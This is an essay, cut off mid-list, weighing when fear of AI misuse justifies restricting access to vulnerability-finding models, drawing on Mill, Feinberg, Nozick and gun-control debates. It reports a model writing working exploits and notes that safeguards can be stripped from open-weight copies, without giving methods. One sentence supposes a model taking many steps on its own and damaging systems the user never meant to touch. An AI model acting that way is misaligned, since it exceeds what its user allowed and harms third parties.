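# When does fear of AI-enabled harm justify illiberal restrictions on access to dual-use capabilities?

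## Dual-use capabilities, limits on access, and what makes a limit illiberal

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can find software flaws that the software's makers have missed. Both people who repair programs and people who break into them want this ability. In 2026 companies and governments began to limit who may use the strongest of these systems. These limits raise the question of whether fear of misuse by a few people can justify keeping a tool from the many who would do no harm, which philosophers have long asked about other tools.

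One such system is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests run by the company's own employees. They placed a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a short instruction to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws, and either reported that it had found none or wrote a bug report with an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and steps to reproduce the attack. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

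A software maintainer wants a bug report to include an exploit because the exploit proves that the flaw is real. An attacker with the same report can use the exploit until the fix reaches people's computers. The difficulty is that the report's text doesn't show which of them will read it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes the general point that whether an output does harm can depend on its context rather than its content.

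There are figures for both defensive and offensive use. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the browser's developers, who fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release after running an early version of the model on their code. Carlini and colleagues had the model write exploits for Firefox flaws that the developers had already patched. It succeeded 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Anthropic reported these exploit results about its own model, and outsiders could check little of the report at the time because more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched and Anthropic would not describe them. The count of 271 is more reliable because it comes from the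 developers who fixed the flaws.

### The terms

A dual-use capability is an ability of a tool or system that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. The harm must be serious because otherwise the category would include almost everything, even a road map, which can help burglars. Dual-use capabilities predate AI. For years, security workers have used fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software and check for crashes. Carlini and colleagues recall that people feared fuzzers would help attackers, and that fuzzers did help them before becoming a standard tool of defence.

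An access restriction is any rule or practice, by a state or a company, that limits who may obtain or use a capability, or for what purpose. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, use the slightly wider term "capabilities interventions", which also covers limits on what developers build. In their account, someone who misuses a capability first obtains it, then does harm with it, then faces the consequences, and a policy can intervene at any of these stages. The earlier a measure applies, the less it can distinguish bad uses from good ones, and the more good uses it prevents. They call this drawback of intervening at the first stage the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

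Open weights are model parameters, the numbers set during training, that have been published for anyone to download, run and modify. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user, but it cannot do this to someone running a downloaded copy. Anderljung and Hazell add that users can strip the safeguards out of their copies. Anyone who wants to restrict such a model therefore has to decide to do so before the weights are published.

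### The ladder of restrictions

Restrictions range from mild to severe, and they burden users who mean no harm. One such user might be a technician who maintains a small hospital's computers and wants to test its software for flaws before a criminal does.

Reporting duties are at the bottom. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The technician will notice no change, except perhaps a higher price.

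The developer can also build in refusals, by training the model or adding a filter so that it declines certain requests. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a ban on any text about violence, which also stops people from analysing novels. The model may refuse the technician who asks for an exploit to confirm a suspected flaw, and she has nobody to explain herself to. Refusals most hinder people whose honest work looks like an attack, as security testing nearly always does.

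Under identity checks, the developer or the firm that rents out the computing power requires customers to identify themselves, much as a bank does. The technician has to fill out a form and lose some privacy, but a researcher who looks for flaws in the systems of a government that retaliates may have to abandon the work.

Trusted access goes further by giving a restricted capability only to users whom the provider has identified and vetted. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way, through Project Glasswing, to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. Our technician can prove who she is and still be left out, because no provider counts a small hospital as a critical partner. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list hospitals and schools among the poorly defended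 systems at risk from AI-assisted attacks. They call programmes like Glasswing important but insufficient on their own.

Delayed release makes everybody wait. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may give the government up to 30 days with a new model before trusted partners receive it. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually gets access after the partners, so the real wait can be longer. The technician's systems stay untested during the wait, but it has an end date, and she may benefit if the firms that make her software use the time to repair it.

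Under licensing, a developer needs the state's permission before it builds or releases a model. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would require this for advanced models. A new federal department would grant the permits, and *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that its secretary could define "advanced" and change the definition later. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would instead give the government the power to block models. Under either bill, the technician gets only what the government has allowed. She never learns about the tool that a developer abandoned because it doubted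 it would get a permit, so this loss is hard to count.

A ban on open weights would stop her from running a copy of the model inside the hospital's own network, where nothing is sent to an outside company. She would then depend on a vendor's prices and terms of use.

The most severe limits are criminal penalties for possession. The Sanders and Casar bill comes close to this for superintelligence. It would forbid people to build or acquire it, with up to 20 years in prison for some who recklessly break the law, including individuals outside any company. Superintelligence as the bill defines it is still theoretical, and the technician's tool is far from it. But if a legislature applied the same kind of rule to flaw-finding models, she would commit a crime by having a file on a disk, whatever she meant to do with it. Tam reports that no federal proposal of this sort had become law by November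 2026.

The order is only approximate. A three-year delay would hurt the technician more than needing a licence that takes a week to get, and a refusal is milder if she can appeal it.

### The presumption of liberty, and "illiberal"

The presumption of liberty is the view that whoever restricts an action must justify the restriction. On this view, whoever keeps the tool from the technician must give her a reason, and she doesn't have to explain why she wants it. If the arguments on both sides are inconclusive, she gets the tool.

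Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), sets a high bar for justifying restrictions: the state should not limit freedom on the strength of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". By that standard, a licence requirement needs a kind of justification that public spending on defences does not, because only the licence requirement takes away a freedom. Read strictly, the standard gives every reasonable sceptic a veto over any precaution on which experts disagree, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect experts to keep disagreeing about AI risk. A defender of restriction can answer that waiting for agreement is also a policy, and that people may be harmed by it. A weaker presumption, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions but gives sceptics no veto, is much less controversial. Even Anderljung and Hazell, who think that limits on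 access will become increasingly necessary, tell developers and governments to prefer measures that act later in the chain leading to harm wherever those are enough.

Some restrictions need more justification than others. The journalist Derek Thompson had argued that AI is abnormal enough to compel "extraordinary" regulation, but he did not define the word. In a 2026 essay responding to him, Kapoor and Narayanan defined it by three factors. First, an extraordinary intervention tends to be precautionary, meaning it acts on anticipated harm rather than harm that has occurred or been demonstrated, and it is more extraordinary still if a milder measure would do. Second, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool and the public that uses it well. Third, it bypasses the normal processes of government, for instance by emergency declaration, so that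 those who impose it escape democratic accountability. One factor is enough to make a measure extraordinary to some degree, and each further one raises the bar for justification.

This report uses Kapoor and Narayanan's factors to define an illiberal restriction, although they do not offer them for that purpose. Each factor corresponds to something liberals ordinarily ask of the state: that it wait for evidence, leave the blameless alone, and answer for what it does. A restriction is illiberal to the extent that it departs from these norms by acting on predicted harm, burdening people who do no wrong, or bypassing accountable procedure. The more illiberal a restriction is, the more justification it needs, but it is not necessarily wrong. The definition therefore does not prejudge whether a restriction is justified, even though its factors come from two critics of restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan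 themselves accept that precaution is sometimes warranted.

### Three examples

A speed limit restricts drivers who have hit nobody, so in one sense it too acts on a prediction, but that prediction rests on a long record of crashes. The limit burdens careful drivers along with reckless ones, but the burden is light, and because it covers only the risky conduct, they can still drive. Elected bodies are accountable for the limit, and drivers can contest fines in court. Speed limits therefore score low on one factor, the burden on innocent people, and close to zero on the others, which fits the fact that hardly anyone calls them illiberal. Almost every general rule burdens some innocent people, so that burden can't settle much by itself.

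Suppose a company builds a flaw-finding model and declines to sell it to the public, much as Anthropic did in April. The company is acting on a forecast of harm, the people it turns away have done nothing wrong, and it has not consulted a legislature, though nobody expects it to. Simply counting these factors would make the refusal more illiberal than the speed limit, which seems wrong. The factors apply only to restrictions on liberty, and whether a seller's refusal is one is a separate question.

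A state order to withdraw a model already on sale can be illiberal on every criterion. The official who signs it may know of the danger only from tests, every user loses the tool, and the executive may act without any new law. This happened in June 2026, when export controls forced two Anthropic models off public access, an episode that the Center for American Progress calls part of an emerging system of de facto licensing. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, under which only a federal judge could halt a model, at the request of the Department of Commerce. The judge would need a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A developer has an obvious interest in a threshold that high. Users would still lose the tool under such an order, but it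 would be far less illiberal than an official's directive because it would be answerable to a court and tied to a stated danger.

In the newsletter essay *What Really Needs a Pause*, akmaier objects to the June directive because it excluded people by nationality. This objection fits the factors badly, since a properly enacted statute backed by good evidence could also do so. Unequal treatment is best seen as a more serious form of the second factor, because it determines which blameless people bear the burden.

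### When a company refuses to sell

On a familiar liberal view, a private company that refuses to serve someone takes away nobody's liberty. The technician is as free after Anthropic turns her down as she was before it built the model, and a law that forced Anthropic to sell to her would restrict the company's own liberty. A refusal by one seller among many is an access restriction in the sense defined above, but it is only an inconvenience. The company needs no more justification for it than a publisher needs for rejecting a manuscript.

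That view holds only if there are other sellers. If one company holds a capability that people need and cannot get elsewhere, its refusal restricts them almost as much as a law would, and they cannot vote the company out. Selective supply worsens the problem. When a model goes to large firms but not to small ones, the small ones fall behind rivals that can use it to test their products. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* criticizes the current approach to restriction for concentrating power over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies.

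A developer's market power depends on how long its lead lasts. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. If they are right, a single company's refusal usually causes only a short delay, though a few months is a long time for a hospital with an unpatched security flaw. The refusal looks much more like a restriction of liberty if all the leading developers adopt the same policy, or if the law stops others from catching up.

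State pressure also changes the case, because the decision may then not be the company's. Executive Order 14409 leaves developers free to stay out of the government's review. Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) stresses that section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains why this disclaimer may have little effect. The leading developers sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. An agency can give bidders credit for taking part in the review, and later tenders can make participation a requirement. FedRAMP, a federal security programme for cloud providers, started as guidance, became in practice a requirement for selling to the government, and was eventually written into statute. Prime contractors can also pass the demand on to suppliers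 who have never signed a government contract. The companies had also just seen how the government might respond to defiance. After a contract dispute, it had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told agencies to stop using its technology, until a court temporarily blocked both measures.

One objection is that a customer may choose what it buys, and a supplier who changes a product to win an order has not lost any freedom. The companies also bargained. The review window shrank from 90 days to 30 before the president signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. But Tillipman observes that no ordinary customer also writes the rules and controls access to the market. A government that can punish a supplier for refusing, by means unrelated to the quality of the product, is acting as more than a customer.

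If a company would have refused access even without the threat, the refusal is its own, and only market power can turn it into a restriction of liberty. Otherwise, the state has restricted access through a private firm, and the three factors apply in full. The third applies especially, since no legislature voted on the decision and no court can easily review it when it is officially the company's. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the threat caused a refusal. The government finished its framework for the reviews in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished in September. When Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October, the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

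## May everyone be restricted because a few would do harm?

Nobody claims that the hospital technician will attack anyone. A liberal who objects to keeping a flaw-finding model from her can argue as follows:

1. The state may limit a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others.
2. Most people who would use a dual-use capability would harm no one.
3. When someone does use it for harm, that person's free choice stands between the tool and the harm, so the misuser alone is responsible.
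4. The state may therefore not restrict the many because of what a few would do.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because limiting a harmless person's liberty might prevent someone else from doing harm. To make it follow, the objector has to read the first premise more strictly, to mean that the state may restrict only conduct that is itself harmful.

### Two versions of the harm principle

Philosophers call the opening premise the harm principle and usually trace it to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Duff and Marshall's *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (2015) points out that Mill moves between two principles within a single paragraph. He first allows society to coerce people only to prevent harm to others, then requires that the conduct it wants to deter be likely to harm someone. Under what Duff and Marshall call the Harm Prevention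 Principle, there is a reason to criminalise conduct if doing so efficiently prevents harm, whereas under their Harmful Conduct Principle the reason is that the conduct itself wrongfully harms or endangers others. Edwards's *Harm Principles* separates 24 possible versions, by Duff and Marshall's count, and warns that many objections to "the harm principle" affect only some of them.

Drink-driving laws show how the Harmful Conduct Principle differs from the Harm Prevention Principle. Suppose a driver has taken tests and knows that she still drives safely when slightly over the legal alcohol limit. The Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to punish her, because she endangers nobody, but the Harm Prevention Principle does if a fixed limit is an efficient way to prevent crashes. Gun licences raise the same problem, since someone without a licence may be just as safe as someone with one.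 Anyone who rejects AI access rules because they burden harmless people must also reject fixed alcohol limits and gun licences, or explain why AI is different. Duff and Marshall themselves doubt that the Harmful Conduct Principle works as a limit on what the state may do.

Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, is less willing to accept rules that catch harmless people. She is reviewing a book by the criminal-law theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who defend such rules partly on the ground that a legislature often can't draft a narrower one. Ferzan replies that this does not authorise the state to punish everyone the rule covers. A lower standard of proof would likewise convict more of the guilty, but it would also convict more innocent people. In her view, a driver who runs a red light at noon with nobody in sight does no wrong,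 and the law should not treat it as an offence. She asks whether the state could at some point identify the people who fall outside a rule's purpose and let them go.

Ferzan's objection applies fully to a law that would make the technician a criminal for possessing a file, but it has only limited force against vetting, because a provider that turns her away does not punish her. Ferzan's remedy also makes sense for milder rules. If a restriction is broad enough to cover harmless people, they should have some way to show that it need not apply to them.

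### How much a harmless majority counts

Most people who want a flaw-finding model would probably harm no one, but selling it to everyone could still lead to harm. In *Gun Control* (2000), the philosopher Hugh LaFollette illustrates why with drunk driving. One person who drives home drunk might hurt someone, but if the law permits everyone to drive drunk, people will certainly get hurt, although nobody can name them in advance. A legislature decides about policies, so it has to consider the total risk. Selling the model to the technician may carry almost no risk, while selling it to anyone who asks will almost certainly supply some criminals.

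LaFollette adds that most people already accept restrictions on groups whose members are mostly harmless. American law generally bars released felons from owning guns, even though probably only a minority of them would hurt anyone. One reply is that felons have forfeited the right, but LaFollette finds this weak because they regain other rights after release, such as protection from unlawful searches. He thinks they are barred because they are judged too risky as a group. The example supports restricting people when there is some evidence that they are risky, so it gives less support to restricting the technician, who belongs to no group with a bad record.

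The reasoning about totals also has no obvious limit. Mill warned that almost any legitimate freedom can fairly be said to make some kind of crime easier. Kitchen knives contribute to some deaths every year, yet no one proposes to license them. A legislature therefore needs a way to decide how much risk justifies a restriction.

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), the standard modern treatment of the harm principle, argues that the graver a possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state may prohibit the conduct that threatens it. The legislature weighs the risk, which combines gravity and probability, against the value of the conduct to the person who engages in it and to others. The more valuable the conduct, the more risk it is reasonable to accept. In Ferzan's summary, Simester and von Hirsch arrange similar considerations into steps. They first consider the gravity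 and likelihood of the harm, then weigh the value of the conduct and the intrusion on people's choices, and finally check that the prohibition does not infringe rights such as privacy or free expression.

Some activities are dangerous only when certain people do them. Feinberg uses the example of alcohol. Most drinkers hurt nobody, but some become violent. If legislators can't tell in advance who will, they have to compare the harm from permitting everyone to drink with the loss from forbidding everyone, including the loss to harmless drinkers. If they can identify the dangerous people with reasonable accuracy, they can require a licence and deny it to those people, though sorting by group always misjudges some individuals.

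On these maxims, the same proportion of misusers can justify very different rules. If one user in ten thousand forges receipts with an image editor, the state should prosecute the forgers and leave the editor alone. If one in ten thousand could shut down a region's hospitals with a model that finds software flaws, the case for restriction is much stronger. But while harmless drinking does nothing to reduce drunken violence, people who use the model to repair software reduce the same harm that misusers cause, so taking it away from them could leave hospitals less safe.

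Feinberg's maxims list what a legislature should weigh but not how much weight to give each consideration. Courts use formal proportionality tests to constrain this kind of weighing. Simester and von Hirsch make the more basic objection that weighing treats liberty as just one more consideration. Their answer draws on the idea that people are responsible for their own choices.

### The misuser's free choice

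The law does not normally prohibit an activity just because it makes a wrong easier to commit, if committing the wrong takes a separate decision. Michael Huemer uses this point to defend gun owners in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003), and it applies equally well to the technician.

Von Hirsch calls harms of this sort remote because they depend on something beyond the conduct that the law would forbid. Duff and Marshall describe the three kinds he distinguishes. In abstract endangerment, the conduct is generally dangerous but may be safe in the particular case, such as driving over the alcohol limit. Accumulative harms arise only if many people do the same thing, as when they throw garbage into a river. With intervening choices, one person's conduct makes it easier for another to do harm, as when someone leaves a gun in a car and a thief takes it and shoots somebody. Most deliberate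 misuse of AI involves an intervening choice, since a developer supplies a model and a customer decides to use it in an attack.

As Ferzan reports their view, Simester and von Hirsch hold that the state may not blame one person for what another does merely because harm was probable, since people have a right to be treated as separate agents who answer for their own acts. They hold that the state may impute the harm to the first person only if that person was "normatively involved" in the later wrong. Encouraging a crime or advising someone on how to commit it counts as involvement, but doing something that others may imitate does not. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* similarly objects to punishing beggars on the theory that begging signals to criminals that nobody polices the area.

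For products, Simester and von Hirsch propose a "core function" test. Cars have legitimate uses and military flamethrowers do not, so only the person who supplies the flamethrower is involved in what the buyer does with it. In borderline cases, the law should also require that the supplier intended a criminal use. By this test, the supplier of a model trained only to lock up victims' files for ransom is involved in what its users do, but the supplier of a general flaw-finding model is not. Advice is harder to judge, because a locksmith who explains to a burglar how to defeat a particular alarm is clearly involved in the burglary, but a developer may not know that its model has given the same explanation. Ferzan thinks Simester and von Hirsch define responsibility too narrowly in general.

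Imputation determines whom the state may condemn, but it does not require the state to leave the supply of a tool unregulated. Duff and Marshall suggest that citizens may have a responsibility to attend to at least some of the ways their conduct helps others do harm. People will disagree about what this responsibility requires, so a prudent legislature will write definite rules about who may own a gun and how to store it. Those rules will bind some people who pose no danger.

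The technician might still feel insulted. Simester and von Hirsch think that forbidding a competent adult to do something harmless, because she might be tempted to do harm later, treats her like a child. Ferzan gives the example of a state that bans crowbars because it doesn't trust people with them. She distinguishes punishing someone from stopping him. A man who buys burglar's tools in order to break into a house has no standing to complain when others act on his intention and stop him. The technician has shown no such intention, so she does have standing. The seller can fairly answer that it can't yet distinguish her from the burglar, but that answer is no longer good enough once she has proved who she is and what she wants the model for.

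The intervening choice also matters less as the possible harm grows. LaFollette imagines a National Nuclear Weapons Association whose slogan is that tactical nuclear weapons don't kill people, people do. The slogan is true, but it is no reason to sell such weapons. The user may also not have chosen the harm at all, as when a model takes many steps on its own and damages a system the user never meant to touch.

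### Mill on the sale of poisons

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill discussed the same problem with poisons, which Victorian households used for ordinary purposes and murderers used too. He treated restrictions on their sale as a question about the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. Applied to AI, this means that anyone restricting access has to justify the technician's loss of it, while a developer's lost sales are a separate matter of economic policy.

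Mill accepted that the state may take precautions before a crime happens, and that anyone may stop a person who is evidently preparing one. He also thought that governments abuse this preventive power more easily than the power to punish. He wrote that if people bought poisons only to commit murder, it would be right to ban their manufacture and sale. But people also buy them for innocent and useful purposes, so a restriction aimed at murderers also restricts everyone else. By this reasoning, a state could ban a tool that served only to extort money from hospitals, but not a flaw-finding model, which also has legitimate uses.

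Mill accepted warning labels, since no buyer could want to remain unaware that a drug is poisonous. For an AI system, the equivalent is a published account of what the model can do and how it might go wrong. Labels help careful users avoid accidents but don't stop criminals.

Mill recommended guarding against the criminal use of poisons with what Jeremy Bentham had called "preappointed evidence", records made in advance in case of a later dispute. The seller would ask what the poison was for and enter the answer in a register, along with the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the exact quality and quantity sold. If the buyer had no medical prescription, the law might require a third person to be present. Mill thought these rules would hardly hinder honest buyers but would make it much harder to misuse the poison undetected.

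A company that runs a model on its own servers can easily keep such a register. It can check the technician's identity, ask her purpose, and have her employer confirm it in place of the third person. But it can also record every question she asks and every file she uploads, whereas Mill's shopkeeper learned nothing about what happened after the buyer left. The case for a register of sales therefore does not justify a complete log of use, which would need its own defence and limits on who may read it and how long the company may keep it.

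Mill rejected a rule that every buyer must produce a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. Trusted access has the same defect when it leaves out small hospitals. But Mill objected to requiring the certificate in all cases, and his own scheme excused buyers with a prescription from bringing a witness. The AI equivalent would let recognised institutions in quickly and offer everyone else a slower route with more record-keeping. Raising the price of access could also exclude people, since, as Mill noted about taxes on alcohol, a price increase amounts to a prohibition for those who can't afford it.

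Mill's discussion of alcohol offers two more remedies. First, he would let only people of known or vouched-for respectability sell drink for consumption on the spot, and he would withdraw the licence of a seller whose house became a meeting place for criminals. He would not limit the number of pubs just to make drink harder to get, since that inconveniences everyone because some would abuse the opportunity. On this approach, the state could license the firms that host powerful models and close down negligent ones, but it should not limit their number to make access scarce. Second, Mill would place special restrictions on a man already convicted of violence while drunk. A provider acts in the same spirit when it closes the account of a customer it has caught planning attacks, as does a court when it bars a convicted hacker from using such models.

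The register works by making criminals afraid of being caught. For that to be enough, investigators must be able to trace the harm to a purchase and reach the purchaser, and the harm must be small enough that punishment afterwards is an adequate response. A poisoning in a Victorian town usually met these conditions. An attack on a hospital, launched from another country under a stolen name, may meet none of them, and punishment would come too late for civilisation-scale harms. Once the first copy of a model's open weights is released, nobody can keep a register of everyone who obtains them. Mill's preference for records over permission is therefore a strong guide for hosted models and recoverable harms, and a weaker one elsewhere.

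### Compensating the people left out

Suppose the state restricts the model anyway, and for good reasons. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks what it then owes to people like the technician. He considers a society that would let anyone take risks with others as long as the victims were compensated. One problem is that people dread some harms even if they know they will be compensated, and payments to victims do nothing for everyone else who was afraid. So Nozick allows a prohibition on some risky conduct, but his principle of compensation requires those who forbid an activity because it might harm others to make up for the disadvantage they impose on the people they stop.

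His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. The driver might never have caused an accident, and without a car he is worse off than other people in ordinary life. Those who gain safety from the ban owe him enough to remove that disadvantage, for instance by helping to pay for taxis, but not whatever price he would have demanded to give up driving. The principle covers only activities that people generally engage in and that matter to their lives. A man who wants to play Russian roulette on strangers can claim no compensation when others stop him.

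Money alone would be a poor substitute for the technician, because she can't buy the restricted tool with it. The public could instead pay a vetted firm to test the hospital's software, or make sure she gets repairs as soon as partners with access find the flaws. This kind of help is also hard to exploit, because a criminal who asked for free repairs to his own computers would gain little he could use against others.

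It is less clear whether lacking a brand-new tool counts as a disadvantage. The technician is worse off relative to attackers or better-connected hospitals once they have such a model. Until then, a defender of restriction could say that she is no worse off than before, since nobody had one a few years ago. The claim of a student who wants to learn security work is harder to measure, because he loses a possible career. A hobbyist who only wanted to experiment may have no claim under Nozick's principle.

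On Nozick's view, the duty to compensate arises when the state imposes the restriction, not when a company declines to sell. The duty also gives a government a reason to keep its restrictions narrow, because it must pay for the defences it takes away. Without the duty, harmless users bear the loss, and it doesn't appear in the government's budget.

### Guns as the hard comparison

These arguments have been tested for decades in the debate over guns, which protect some people and kill others. Huemer defends a prima facie right to own a gun, meaning one that carries real weight but can be overridden by strong enough reasons. He derives most of its weight from the right of self-defence. In his example, a killer breaks into a house and an accomplice holds the victim down. The accomplice does something close to murder, although he injures nobody himself. Huemer thinks it would be comparably wrong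 for the accomplice to run off with a gun that the victim kept by the bed, and that a gun ban does much the same to many people, some of whom will die as a result. He holds that it is wrong to murder one person even to prevent several killings, so he concludes that a ban would have to save many times as many lives as were lost because of it. He recognises that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, will reject this step.

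If Huemer is right, justifying a rule that stops the technician from defending her hospital takes far more than a small net gain in safety. In *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* (2019), the standard is instead whether a policy increases each person's expected security, given what the government knows. By that standard, outside special circumstances, a gun control measure would only need to make people safer on average to be justifiable as protection of their security. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* (2019), Huemer defends his original argument against a related claim by Nicholas Dixon and Jeff McMahan, that a ban does not violate the right of self-defence because it makes everyone safer overall.

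The philosopher Lester Hunt also objects to McMahan. In a reply quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he argues that if I have no further say in my defence once some agency has made me safe, what I have is no longer a right of self-defence. His earlier paper, *The Right to Arms as a Means-Right* (2011), argues that the right to defend oneself includes a right to arms. PhilPapers' *Gun Control* lists "The Liberal Basis of the Right to Bear Arms" (2000), which he wrote with Todd Hughes, among the works that justify gun ownership by self-defence. Citing Hughes and Hunt, LaFollette grants that respect for individual liberty weighs against a ban, and that a benefit to society would not be enough to justify one if gun ownership were a fundamental right.

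LaFollette denies that owning a gun is a fundamental right. Free speech is part of living well whatever a person's aims are, while a gun is only a means to some aims. He still accepts a lesser right to own one, derived from the general right to be left alone, so the state needs good evidence before it interferes. The technician's claim to a flaw-finding model is like the claim to a gun. She needs the model to protect patients, and she would lose little if something else protected them equally well.

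Even after decades of records, the two sides of the gun control debate read the evidence differently. LaFollette relies on a strong correlation across countries between gun ownership and murder (0.84 for handguns). Huemer answers that within the United States, places with stricter gun laws tend to have more crime. He also cites a survey that implies 2.5 million defensive uses of guns a year. LaFollette points out that only about one percent of the households surveyed reported such a use, so a few false reports would greatly inflate the total. Legislators who want to restrict AI have far fewer records to draw on.

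AI differs from guns most in its purpose. LaFollette calls guns inherently dangerous because people designed them to cause and threaten harm, and he contrasts them with cars, which engineers redesign to make safer. Flaw-finding models are more like cars, since finding a flaw is the first step in repairing it. Other things being equal, the case for banning these models is therefore weaker than the case for banning handguns.

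The scale of possible harm, however, is a stronger reason to restrict AI than guns. Huemer can call the risk from ordinary gun owners small partly because one owner can shoot only a limited number of people. A single flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of organisations at once, so AI could cause serious damage even if a much smaller share of its users misused it. Huemer also notes that in the 75 largest American counties in 1988, over 89 percent of adult murderers already had adult criminal records. We cannot assume that people who misuse AI will have criminal records that a background check would find.

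The self-defense argument for guns applies only partly to AI. A person facing an armed intruder needs a weapon at that moment, and a gun in someone else's house doesn't help. Software defenders can work before an attack, and when a maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the fix benefits, including people who never had access to the model. Huemer's analogy with the man who takes the gun from the bedside is therefore weaker when others are fixing the technician's software for her. It regains its strength if her hospital runs an obscure program that no partner with access to the model will ever test. PhilPapers lists David DeGrazia's proposal to sell guns only to competent people who show a "special need". A similar rule for AI should count a hospital like hers as having such a need.

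The sharpest difference between guns and AI models is that models can be copied. LaFollette reports that thieves take at least half a million guns a year in the United States, and he expects tighter legal sales to shrink the illegal supply and raise its price, so that many teenagers could not get guns. This works because each stolen gun is a single object. A stolen or published model can be copied any number of times at almost no cost, so limiting legal sales afterward would not make it scarce. Practical Ethics discusses the case in which cooperative people surrender their guns and determined criminals keep theirs. Restricting a model whose weights have already spread risks the same result. If the weights are still secure, the restriction keeps the model from both criminals and technicians.

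LaFollette proposes strict liability for handgun owners instead of a ban. He notes that the law already lets people own dynamite for approved purposes and makes them pay for any harm it causes, even if they were not negligent. Under the same rule, a gun owner would pay if someone stole the gun and shot a person with it. Owners could buy insurance, or perhaps be required to. A similar rule for hosted models would give the developer a strong reason to guard its weights and screen its customers, while leaving it free to serve the technician. For open weights, the rule would come close to a ban, because no insurer could estimate what every future user of a copy might do.

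## Fear and evidence: how speculative the threats of biological and cyber misuse are

Feinberg's legislature must weigh the probability of a harm as well as its gravity. There is very little record from which to estimate that probability for the worst uses of AI. Officials and companies that restrict access rely on tests and analogies instead, and some of the pressure on them comes from fear.

### What fear does to judgment

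In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes two habits that make fear a poor guide to policy. The first is availability, which means that people judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can recall an example. They buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and let it lapse as the memory fades. The second is probability neglect, which means that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and think very little about how likely it is.

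Sunstein draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. Making the shock 99 times as likely raised the amount people would pay by less than half.

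Most people dread an engineered epidemic far more than a shock. Someone who pictures it vividly may support the same restrictions whether the yearly chance is one in a hundred or one in a million, although those are very different cases under Feinberg's maxims. Sunstein also worries that a frightened majority accepts limits on liberty too easily when the limits fall on somebody else. Most voters have never wanted a flaw-finding model, so they lose nothing noticeable when the hospital technician is refused one.

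But fear can be right before anyone can prove it. Sunstein notes that availability can also lead people to neglect a danger if they can't recall an example of it. In February 2020 he wrote a newspaper column that attributed much of the alarm about the new coronavirus to probability neglect, and within a month he was defending very costly precautions. The psychology in the column was sound, but he could not use it to predict how far the virus would spread. Dan Kahan and three co-authors, reviewing *Laws of Fear* in 2006, objected more generally to treating fear as a miscalculation of risk, since emotions also express what people value.

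Explaining why people are afraid does not establish how likely the harm is. Fear is a good reason to investigate a danger and pay for tests, but a measure that takes something away from harmless people requires evidence that would persuade even someone who was not afraid.

### Five grades of evidence

Evidence about misuse can be sorted roughly from weak to strong:

1. A threat scenario describes how somebody could use a system to do harm.
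2. A capability test measures what the system can do on set tasks.
3. A controlled uplift trial compares people who have the system with similar people who don't. "Uplift" is the improvement that the system gives them.
4. Attempted misuse means that a real person has tried to do harm with a real system.
5. Realised harm means that somebody has suffered a loss, and investigators can trace part of it to the system.

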